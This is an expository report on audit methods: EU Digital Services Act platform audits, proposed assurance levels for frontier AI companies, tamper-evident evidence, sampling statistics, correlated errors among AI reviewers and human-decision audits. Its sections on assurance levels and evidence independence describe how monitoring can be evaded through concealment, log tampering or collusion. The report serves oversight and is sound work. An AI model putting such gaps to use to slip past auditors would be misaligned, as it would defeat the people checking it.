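*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. All four audits covered August 2023 to June 2024. The paper examines three duties that are hard to judge from paperwork alone. Two of them concern profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone is like or wants.

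| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube tells minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate | Accepted the age that users state | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, and gave a disclaimer on the wider duty to protect minors |
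| Target no ads by profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that a contract makes whoever controls a campaign's data responsible for it | Tested whether the system blocks ads with banned keywords |

None of the checks in the last row would catch indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" may still be able to target people who watch videos about sugar-free baking, and the audits did not measure whether that happens.

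#### Whose definition, and whose word

The act forbids showing profiled ads to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook, the auditors took this to mean users whose stated age makes them minors. Facebook's owner, Meta, shows no ads to users it identifies as minors, so the main way it could break the rule is by mistaking a child for an adult. But the auditors' definition counts a 13-year-old who enters a false birth year as an adult, so the audit doesn't test for this mistake. The definition has some basis, since the act doesn't require platforms to collect extra data to establish users' ages, but the auditors could still have estimated how many children it counts as adults.

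The contract between EY and Meta helps to explain this. According to Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the two agreed that EY would give no "opinions of legal interpretation" and that Meta would define ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The audits did at least make the definitions public, so outsiders can now dispute them. For example, Facebook considers a decision on a complaint timely if it comes within 72 hours. It defines posting illegal content "frequently" as seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block.

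EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. EU rules require an auditor to run tests only if she still has "reasonable doubts" after her other checks. An auditor who reads only the platform's documents may never have such doubts, although Holznagel argues that criticism from regulators and researchers should count as grounds for them.

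A platform's own statements can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

#### Why the franker report came out worse

KPMG wrote that it could not assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems, so it could not determine whether changing the settings had properly altered recommendations throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive conclusions despite similar difficulties.

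All four audits followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work. An auditor who writes that she lacks sufficient evidence can't give a positive conclusion, but how much evidence is sufficient depends on the question. EY asked whether Facebook had the settings, which one visit to the site could show. KPMG asked whether the settings had worked all year. Holznagel reports complaints from campaign groups that Facebook's option to turn off profiled recommendations does not stay selected. EY did not mention these complaints, which someone could have checked by logging in again the next day.

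A platform that can choose its auditor has a reason to prefer an audit that asks an easier question. Whoever commissions the audit can prevent that choice by writing the question into the contract (for example, "Do the settings still work after a week of use?") and requiring the auditor to report the test, sample and result with each conclusion.

The study covers only four reports, one by KPMG and three by EY, so it can't separate differences between the audit firms from differences between the platforms. TikTok may simply have complied less well. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. The researchers also develop automated tests of platforms, and acknowledge that their background may lead them to stress technical gaps.

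Other reviews support the same conclusion, however. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked the tools that influencers use to label advertising. The auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but found every platform compliant. The Knight-Georgetown Institute said that comparing the audits of recommender systems was like "comparing apples to artichokes". Auditors do reach negative conclusions on some duties, and by KPMG's count, those on content moderation, such as handling complaints, drew the most in the 2024/2025 round. This may be because an auditor can check a complaint's dates in a log.

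### A behavioural test for advertising to minors

Solarova and colleagues propose to test the ban on profiled ads by imitating users:

1. The auditor creates two sets of automated accounts, one with ages from 14 to 17 and one from 18 to 25. Both sets have the same mix of interests (such as beauty, gaming and fitness), genders and EU countries.
2. Each account searches for and watches videos on its topic, so that the platform can learn the interest.
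3. For 20 days, each account uses the platform for up to an hour a day and records what it sees.
4. The auditor counts the ads that match each account's interest. If the minors' count is not significantly lower than the adults', she concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

The test would produce evidence that none of the four audits contained, but the rule in the last step could lead to the wrong verdict. With only a few accounts, chance could hide a real difference, and the auditor would accuse a platform that had done nothing wrong. With thousands of accounts, a platform could pass by profiling minors slightly less than adults, although the law forbids profiling minors at all. It would be better to compare minors with each other. Suppose gaming ads make up 10% of the ads shown to minors who like fitness. If they also make up 10% of the ads shown to minors who like gaming, the ads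 don't depend on the interest, whereas a share of 40% would show that they do.

Many of the same researchers then ran a smaller version on TikTok. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used three pairs of accounts over ten days, each with one minor and one adult who shared an interest. AI models classified the 7,095 videos and found advertising in 1,346 of them. Minors saw fewer formal ads, the kind that advertisers pay TikTok to show, and these ads did not match the minors' interests. But videos in which influencers or brands promoted products did match minors' interests, 5 to 8 times more strongly than formal ads matched adults' interests. The match was strongest in videos that nobody had labelled as advertising.

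TikTok therefore seems to obey the rule, because the act counts promotion as advertising only if the platform itself is paid for it. Even a perfect compliance check would have missed most of the targeted advertising that reached these children. Three pairs of accounts are too few to show how common this is across TikTok. Automated accounts also vary less in their behavior than real teenagers, and *Beyond the Checkbox* acknowledges that researchers often can't replicate such tests.

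### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The level describes how sure the auditor can be of her conclusion, given her access, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Could detect | Could miss |
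|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, release decisions, staff from many departments | Sloppy practice; favourable test results that the company cherry-picked | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
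| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, surprise visits, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; chips altered before delivery |

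At AAL-1, an auditor might report that she queried the system for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but she still relies heavily on what the company told her. At AAL-2, she might report that she repeated the company's tests, got the same results, and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. She then relies mainly on what she checked, although she assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

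An AAL-2 auditor also confirms that the system she tests is the one customers use, because a company may run dozens of versions, some with weaker filters or more permissions than its best-known product.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic would be long enough for AAL-2, but the level also depends on what the auditor can see and check.

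The levels are a proposal, and the "could detect" column contains expert judgements. A later section describes an experiment that measured what audit teams with different access found.

The same idea is useful when auditing a benefits office. Reading documents the office chose and recalculating 400 claims from employers' payroll records support very different conclusions, even if both audits result in a rating of "satisfactory".

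### Whether someone could have changed the evidence

Access is worth little if someone has edited the records first. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol for auditing AI agents, meaning AI systems that act with little supervision. The auditor grades three kinds of independence from 0 to 3:

- **Principal independence** depends on who controls and pays the auditor.
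- **Substrate independence** depends on whether the auditor's AI tools share components, such as the underlying model, with the system under audit.
- **Evidence independence** depends on who could have altered the records without the auditor noticing.

The grades for evidence make sense for almost any computer record, including the benefits office's log of decisions.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
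|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account of what it did | The system itself, or anyone who runs it |
| 1 | An ordinary log kept by the office or its software supplier | An administrator at either one |
| 2 | A signed log with digests that an outside witness holds | A supplier that writes a false entry in the first place |
| 3 | A log from protected hardware that proves which program produced it | Someone who has broken the hardware's protection |

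An auditor can't tell from an ordinary log alone whether an administrator has rewritten it. An office can make such changes detectable by sending a digest of each day's log to an outside body every evening. A digest is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Six months later, the auditor can recalculate the digests and compare them with the ones the outside body holds to see whether anyone has edited the logs since.

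Most offices probably have only ordinary logs, but an auditor can compare them with records the office doesn't control. For example, if the log lists 48,200 refusals in June and the printing contractor billed for 51,700 refusal letters, someone has to explain the other 3,500. There may be an innocent reason, such as reprints.

Auditors can falsify evidence too. In November 2025 a UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, according to Albert. The case is a reason to let a second auditor see the first one's files, although it was unrelated to X.

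#### Records that stop too early

A record can be authentic and still incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of each one. In 74 of those cases, its software had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digest of such a file would be valid, but only for the part before the cut. Checking the length doesn't reliably reveal changes either, because 294 of the 298 pages that changed between readings kept the same length.

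The protocol therefore requires each important record to have a "declared scope", which states whether the reading finished, what population the record came from, and what was left out and why. Without it, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part she has. She should be suspicious of an export with exactly 100,000 rows, or a year's log that begins in February. She can also check whether a few cases from paper files or complaints appear in the data.

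#### Two models with the same blind spot

Auditors increasingly use AI to read records, which makes the second kind of independence important. Suppose the office's AI model misses 10% of faults and so does the auditor's. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the probability that both miss it is

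p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the 10% miss rate. With ρ = 0.44, this gives 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%, which is five times as high.

Ghanem and Al-Bander take the figure of 0.44 from a study of nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent judges. The judges were grading AI-written text, not auditing, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to, even when they come from different companies. A person who recalculates the claims, or a simple program that applies the statute's formula, is a more independent check. Either can still go wrong if they use the same incomplete export.

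An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so a strong grade for who pays the auditor cannot hide weak evidence. For example, an audit gets a 0 if a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor uses the office's own AI model to read the system's own account of itself. Two audits with the same overall grade can have different weaknesses, so a report should give all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate detection rates for different audits from assumed values, and nobody has yet measured those rates.

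### The case for limits, and ways to meet it

Organisations can have good reasons to restrict access. A benefits office's files contain diagnoses and bank details, and a list of its fraud checks would help people evade them. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. A company may also worry that an auditor who works for its competitors will pass on its ideas, even unintentionally. Some material is subject to privacy law or to export controls that restrict what foreign nationals may see.

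Privacy is often the easiest of these to protect, because an auditor rarely needs to know who the claimants are. The office can replace names with codes, but it should agree with the auditor on which details to keep. Without the exact dates of payslips, she can't see that two fell in the same month, and without ethnicity, she can't compare error rates between ethnic groups. If even coded files are too sensitive to share, she can write a program that the office runs under her supervision and take away only the totals.

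To protect security and trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a competitor's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and different auditors can examine different parts of the system. Some software lets auditors test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that were not in real use.

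Both the company and the auditor need protection. If the company can watch the auditor's tests, it can prepare its system for the next round. A confidentiality agreement should cover the company's secrets but not the auditor's conclusions, or the company could use it to suppress an unwelcome report.

Auditors and companies will still disagree about some requests. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle these disputes quickly, since a company could otherwise delay until the audit's time runs out. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal as evidence against the company. FTI did not draw one in its audit of X. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments, and FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had met this duty because it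 could not verify that X had kept the documents or even created them. A stricter auditor could have concluded that a platform that can't show its auditor the documents has not met the duty.

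## How many cases to test and what a clean result proves

The auditor who found twelve undated refusals in the benefits office had read 60 files. Suppose the office also makes a grave error in 1% of its decisions. Each file she draws at random has a 99% chance of being free of grave errors, so the chance that all 60 are free of them is 0.99^60, or 55%. That leaves a 45% chance of seeing at least one. In general, if a share p of decisions is faulty and she draws n cases at random, her chance of drawing at least one faulty case is

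1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 cases, the chance is 95%.

| Cases | If 5% are faulty | If 1% are faulty | If 0.1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 36% | 4% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A sample of 300 works about as well for an office that makes ten million decisions as for one that makes ten thousand. It works better for a very small caseload, because the auditor then reads a large part of it. If an office made only 400 decisions and four were faulty, a sample of 300 would include at least one of the four 99.6% of the time.

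### The rule of three

If all 300 files are clean, the error rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n files would have a 5% chance of being clean, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the answer is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 clean files show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of decisions are faulty, while 60 clean files show only that at most about 5% are. In an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, 5% is 5,000 faulty decisions.

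Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that nobody had in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also applies when developers test AI models with a list of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that requiring 299 requests without a harmful answer keeps the risk of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. But developers don't always publish the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean that there were no failures.

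Auditors of public accounts often use smaller samples. In the *Financial Audit Manual* for US federal agencies, GAO (2026) lets an auditor rely on a control, such as a manager's approval of each invoice, if a sample of 45 items shows no lapses. This result shows only with 90% confidence that the lapse rate is below 5%. GAO accepts that confidence level because its auditors also test the payments. An audit of benefit refusals that relied on 45 cases and no other tests would provide much weaker evidence than a GAO audit.

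GAO advises an auditor who finds one lapse in 45 items not to test another 33 unless she planned to in advance, even though its table allows one lapse in a sample of 78. If the true lapse rate is 5%, an auditor who stops at 45 has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting the control. If she allows herself to test the extra 33 after finding one lapse, that chance rises to 14%.

Finding a single fault in software is often reason enough to change the audit plan. Once the auditor knows that the software doubles a claimant's income when two payslips fall in one month, she can search the whole database for such months and count the people affected, which is better than estimating their number from a sample.

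#### What "95%" doesn't mean

The probability that an office is sound after a clean sample of 300 depends partly on how likely a fault was before the audit, so it is not necessarily 95%. For example, if 100 offices make grave errors in 1% of decisions and another 100 make none, samples of 300 would be clean for all the sound offices and about five of the faulty ones. About 5% of the clean results (5 of 105) would then come from faulty offices. With samples of 60, about 55 of the faulty offices would have clean results, making up about 35% of all clean results.

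Vets face the same problem when they must show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) separates the probability that testing would detect an infection from the probability that the cattle are free of it after a clean result. It also requires the vet to choose in advance the lowest infection rate that testing should detect. An audit contract can likewise set in advance the thresholds on its list of disqualifying failures.

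### Reviewers who miss what is in front of them

The figures above hold only if the auditor recognises every fault in the cases she tests. If she recognises only half of them, then at a fault rate of 1% she will find a fault in only 0.5% of cases on average, and her chance of finding at least one in 300 cases falls from 95% to 1 − 0.995^300 = 78%. The upper limit on the fault rate after a clean sample doubles from 1% to 2%. She would need to test about 600 cases to restore the 95% chance.

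Reading more files helps only if the auditor misses faults at random, for instance because she is tired. Suppose instead that half the faults are arithmetic errors, which she always catches, and half are misreadings of the statute, which she never catches. She could read all 100,000 files without finding a single misreading. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in company audits, warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a serious misstatement because she chose the wrong procedure or didn't recognise what she saw.

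The auditor can also sample from the wrong list. The PCAOB's example is a company that leaves some of its debts out of its accounts. Sampling the recorded debts can't reveal the missing ones, but checking later payments may. In the benefits office, the register of decisions won't contain claims that staff lost, so the auditor should draw some cases from the post room's record of incoming forms.

A report of a clean sample should therefore give the reviewer's recognition rate along with the number of cases. Few auditors know this rate, and a later section describes how to measure it with planted faults.

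### Sampling where harm is likely

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 500 contain a grave error. Of those errors, 400 are among 5,000 high-risk cases, such as claims from people with irregular pay. A random sample of 200 decisions has a 1 − 0.995^200 = 63% chance of containing at least one error. If the auditor instead draws 100 of the 200 from the high-risk group, where 8% are faulty, the chance rises above 99.9%.

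She could do even better by drawing all 200 from the high-risk group, but only if she is right about where the risk is. The last column of this table shows what happens if all 500 errors are in the other 95,000 cases.

| How she draws 200 cases | Chance of finding an error if 400 of 500 are in the high-risk group | Chance if none are |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 63% | 63% |
| 100 high-risk, 100 from the rest | Over 99.9% | 41% |
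| All high-risk | Over 99.9% | 0% |

The 100 cases from the rest are therefore included in case there is a fault nobody suspected. The US tax agency takes a similar precaution. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) says that the agency aims most of its audits at returns that look suspicious, but also audits about 15,000 random returns a year, partly to discover new kinds of noncompliance. The number of random audits has been falling, and the agency is under pressure to cut it further, presumably because random audits bring in less money per audit.

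The auditor also needs cases from outside the high-risk group to estimate the overall error rate. She will probably find about eight errors among the 100 high-risk cases and none among the 100 others. Dividing 8 by 200 gives 4%, which is eight times the true rate. She should instead scale up each group separately, which gives 8% of 5,000, or 400 errors, plus an estimate of zero for the other 95,000 cases. By the rule of three, though, the error rate in those cases could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean results, which would mean 2,850 more errors. The sample was very good at finding a fault, but an auditor who needs to know how many there are has to read many more ordinary files.

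An auditor can scale up results from a sample to all cases only if she knows each case's chance of selection, so she should draw cases at random within each group. If a manager picks "typical" high-risk files for her, no formula can correct for that selection.

High risk can also mean severe harm. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling. In a benefits office, those might be the 40 cases in which a family lost its home.

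### The uncertainty of an impact ratio

New York's test of hiring software produces a ratio instead of a count of faults, but chance affects it in the same way. Suppose a tool selects 24 of 100 women and 120 of 400 men. The rates are 24% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.80, which just passes the four-fifths rule. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.77 and the tool would have failed.

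To see how far chance could have moved the ratio, statisticians usually work with its logarithm, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. The standard error of the logarithm is

√((1 − 0.24)/24 + (1 − 0.30)/120) = √0.0375 = 0.194

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Converted back from logarithms, its limits are 0.80 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.194) = 1.46, or 0.55 and 1.17. The data are therefore consistent with a tool that selects women at little more than half the rate of men, and also with one that slightly favours women. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 24 women, so adding more men would hardly narrow the interval.

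A pass means only that the ratio in this group of applicants was at least 0.80. With these numbers of applicants, a tool whose long-run ratio is 0.65 would pass about one time in six, and a tool that treats men and women identically would fail about one time in nine. The whole interval would lie above 0.80 only if the tool had selected at least 33 of the women, a higher rate than the men's.

The ratio is an exact record of what happened to those 500 people, since they were all of last year's applicants. But anyone who wants to know how the tool will treat next year's applicants has to consider last year's a sample.

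With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.71 to 0.90. That would be strong evidence that the tool selects women less often, even though the ratio still passes. Under the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces, a smaller gap can still count against an employer if it is both statistically and practically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere.

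Low ratios are also more likely when an audit compares many groups. If ten groups each had a one in nine chance of falling below 0.80 by luck, and the results were independent, a fair tool would show at least one low ratio about 70% of the time. Using the most selected group as the comparison makes low ratios even more likely, because the highest rate is often inflated by luck. An auditor should therefore publish the interval beside each ratio, and collect more data on a small group before judging its result.

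### When the auditor misses what the auditee missed

Most offices check some of their own decisions, and the faults that remain are the ones their checks missed. An auditor who tends to miss the same kinds of fault will therefore find a smaller share of those that remain than her general record suggests.

The earlier formula for two reviewers with equal miss rates has a general form. If the auditee misses a share a of faults, the auditor misses a share b, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss a fault with probability

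a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If two auditors each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, 4% of failures get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12).

Out of 100 faults, the office misses 20. An independent auditor would recognise 16 of those 20, but the correlated auditor would recognise only eight. She therefore recognises only 40% of the faults the office misses, although she recognises 80% of all faults. If the missed faults affect 1% of decisions and she reads 300 files, her chance of recognising at least one is 70%, compared with 91% for an independent auditor.

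The correlation is highest when the auditor uses the auditee's own tools. If she recalculates incomes with the office's software, she will double the same payslips and confirm every unlawful refusal, however many she checks. Reviewers who share nothing can also fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

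#### AI reviewers

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so switching to a more accurate model may not make an auditor more independent.

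Adding a reviewer model from another company helps, but perhaps not by much. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on a mix of questions. On harder questions the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs. The correlation between pairs of reviewers can therefore understate how often everyone on a large panel misses the same fault.

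*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the source of the previous section's figure of two independent judges. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. An auditor's report that "nine AI reviewers found no fault" is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds.

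These studies used test questions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, came closer to an audit by planting 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by one AI model. Two separate reviews by that model found 43% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by another company's model raised this to 57%. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The experiment was small, but it supports using at least one reviewer from outside the auditee's model family.

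If an auditee declines to disclose which model it uses, Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol limits the grade the auditor can claim for independent tools, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

### Where the formulas fail

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent random draws from a system that doesn't change. This is often untrue of real systems, and the reported sample size then overstates the strength of the evidence.

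A sample spread over a year can easily miss an error that begins late in the year. Suppose an auditor spreads 300 cases evenly over the year, so that 25 fall in December, and a software update on 1 December introduces an error in 1% of decisions. Her chance of drawing at least one affected case is 22%, compared with 95% if the error had been present all year. Clean files from January are no evidence against it, and if she finished testing in June, she has no chance of finding it. GAO requires auditors who test partway through a period to cover the remaining months too. For software, the auditor should get a list of all updates and draw a new sample after each one that could affect decisions.

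**Clusters.** Suppose an agency has 100 equally large branches, and one of them gets every decision wrong because its staff use an old form. The overall error rate is 1%, so an auditor who reads 300 random files from across the agency will probably find the fault. If she saves on travel by reading 30 files at each of ten randomly chosen branches, her chance of finding it is only 10%, the chance that the faulty branch is among the ten. Reading three files from every branch would guarantee that she sees the error, though she would still have to recognise it.

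Usually the files in a branch are only somewhat alike. A common correction divides the number of files by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of files per branch and ρ is the correlation between files in the same branch. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 files give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 77 independent ones. GAO tells auditors to sample each branch separately and draw separate conclusions when branches run their controls differently.

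Software tests can cluster too. Testing a thousand made-up claimants with nearly identical payslips provides little more evidence than testing one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* gives an example from OpenAI, whose reported result came from repeated attempts at one task, which can't be treated as that many independent trials.

To show by sampling that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million decisions, an auditor would need three million clean cases. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean requests to an AI model would do little to distinguish a rate of one catastrophic answer per 100,000 requests from half that rate, shifting the odds between them by less than a factor of two. Random requests also differ from those of an attacker, who will search for one that works.

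Kaur's alternative is a test whose result depends strongly on whether the model is safe. For example, a team of experts might succeed in 90% of attacks on an unsafe model and 10% of attacks on a safe one. One failed attack by that team would be about as much evidence that the model is safe as 4,400 clean requests in a test where an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and a safe one once in 2,000. The team's success rates are invented, and they would be difficult to measure for a real team.

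Ten years without an explosion at a chemical plant are only ten clean cases, too few to rule out a 25% risk of explosion each year. An inspector learns far more by testing whether the emergency valve opens.

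## Auditing decisions made by people

An auditor who has drawn 300 files needs a way to tell which decisions are wrong. She can recalculate an income from payslips, but she has no formula for checking whether a caseworker was right to decide that a claimant's back pain doesn't stop him from working. The auditor has to compare that decision with something else, such as a colleague's decision on the same file, the caseworker's decision on a nearly identical file, or what later happened to the claimant.

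### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first result

The simplest comparison is a blind second review:

1. The auditor draws closed files at random and removes the decision, the caseworker's notes and anything else that reveals the result.
2. A qualified reviewer decides each file as if it were new.
3. Where the two decisions differ, a third person who doesn't know which came first judges whether one is wrong or both are defensible.
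4. The auditor reports the number of disagreements and the number of errors separately.

The reviewer must not see the first decision, because she would then tend to ask only whether it was defensible, and many wrong decisions are defensible.

High agreement can be misleading when most decisions go the same way. Suppose a caseworker and a reviewer each refuse 90% of claims and agree on 91% of them. If each had refused 90% at random, they would have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Their actual agreement is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement: (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Statisticians call this figure kappa.

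The main weakness is that the reviewer sees only the evidence the caseworker collected. If the caseworker never asked for the hospital report, both will refuse the claim, and the audit will record that they agreed. An auditor can reduce this problem by interviewing some claimants again.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal advisory body, recommends reviewers who know the work, have their colleagues' respect and are willing to exercise independent judgement. A reviewer who is junior to the people she checks may fear for her job. The report also recommends that reviews cover support staff. At the US Social Security Administration, a judge decides a disability claim but a staff member may draft the decision, so a review of the judge alone can miss where an error began.

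### Noise audits

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (*Noise*, 2021) define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should be identical. To measure it, an organisation writes a few realistic cases and has many of its professionals judge the same ones independently. It should ask its managers beforehand how much variation they expect, because once they see the results they may say they expected them.

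An insurance company measured how much the premiums set by about 50 of its underwriters differed. In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes the measure as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by their average. If one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700, they differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their average of $13,100.

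That was also the typical result. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the median difference as 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. When 828 executives were asked what variation they would expect in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. Such errors do not cancel out. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, the low quote may win unprofitable business while the high one drives a good customer to a competitor.

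When an office assigns cases without regard to their merits, an auditor can do a rough noise audit using existing records. *Does peer review work* (Ho, 2017) cites two New York immigration judges whose cases were assigned this way. One granted asylum in 6% of cases and the other in 91%. If their caseloads were alike, the two judges would have disagreed on at least 85 of every 100 cases. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, since letting judges use their judgement leads to some variation.

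A noise audit needs no correct answers, which makes it practical where nobody can agree on them, but it therefore can't detect an error that everyone makes. Average squared error has two components:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose five caseworkers estimate a debt that is really €1,000. If their estimates are €800, €900, €1,000, €1,100 and €1,200, the bias is zero, the noise is €141 and the mean squared error is 20,000. If all five estimate €1,141, the mean squared error is almost the same, but the noise is zero, so a noise audit finds nothing. Staff who all applied Robodebt's income averaging would also have looked consistent in a noise audit.

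### Matched applications

The paired tests described at the start of this report can reveal an error that everyone shares, if the error is unequal treatment. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers written applications from invented people and randomly vary one trait.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran one of the largest such audits. They chose 108 big companies and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. They planned to send eight applications for each job in four pairs, usually a day or two apart so that the employer wouldn't notice. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers randomised the rest of the CV, including work history, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within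 30 days.

Researchers sent employers 83,643 job applications. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap varied a good deal between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Gaps were much smaller at companies that called applicants from only a few phone numbers, a sign of central recruitment. The gaps varied little with the supplier of the hiring website, so screening software is unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

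An auditor usually wants to judge one employer, which is much harder than measuring an average across many. With 500 applications from each group and contact rates of 25% and 23%, the standard error of the gap is about 2.7 percentage points if the applications are independent. The average gap in the experiment would therefore be too small to detect reliably at a single company. Earlier experiments were designed to measure averages, and the three that *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reanalyses sent only four or eight applications to each job.

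By using the results from all the companies to judge each one, Kline and colleagues identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants. Their method keeps the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one of the 23. In a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) sorted 97 of the companies into four grades. The five with the worst grade contacted white applicants about 22% more often than Black ones, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps. A regulator could use such grades to decide whom to investigate, though a court would probably want more evidence.

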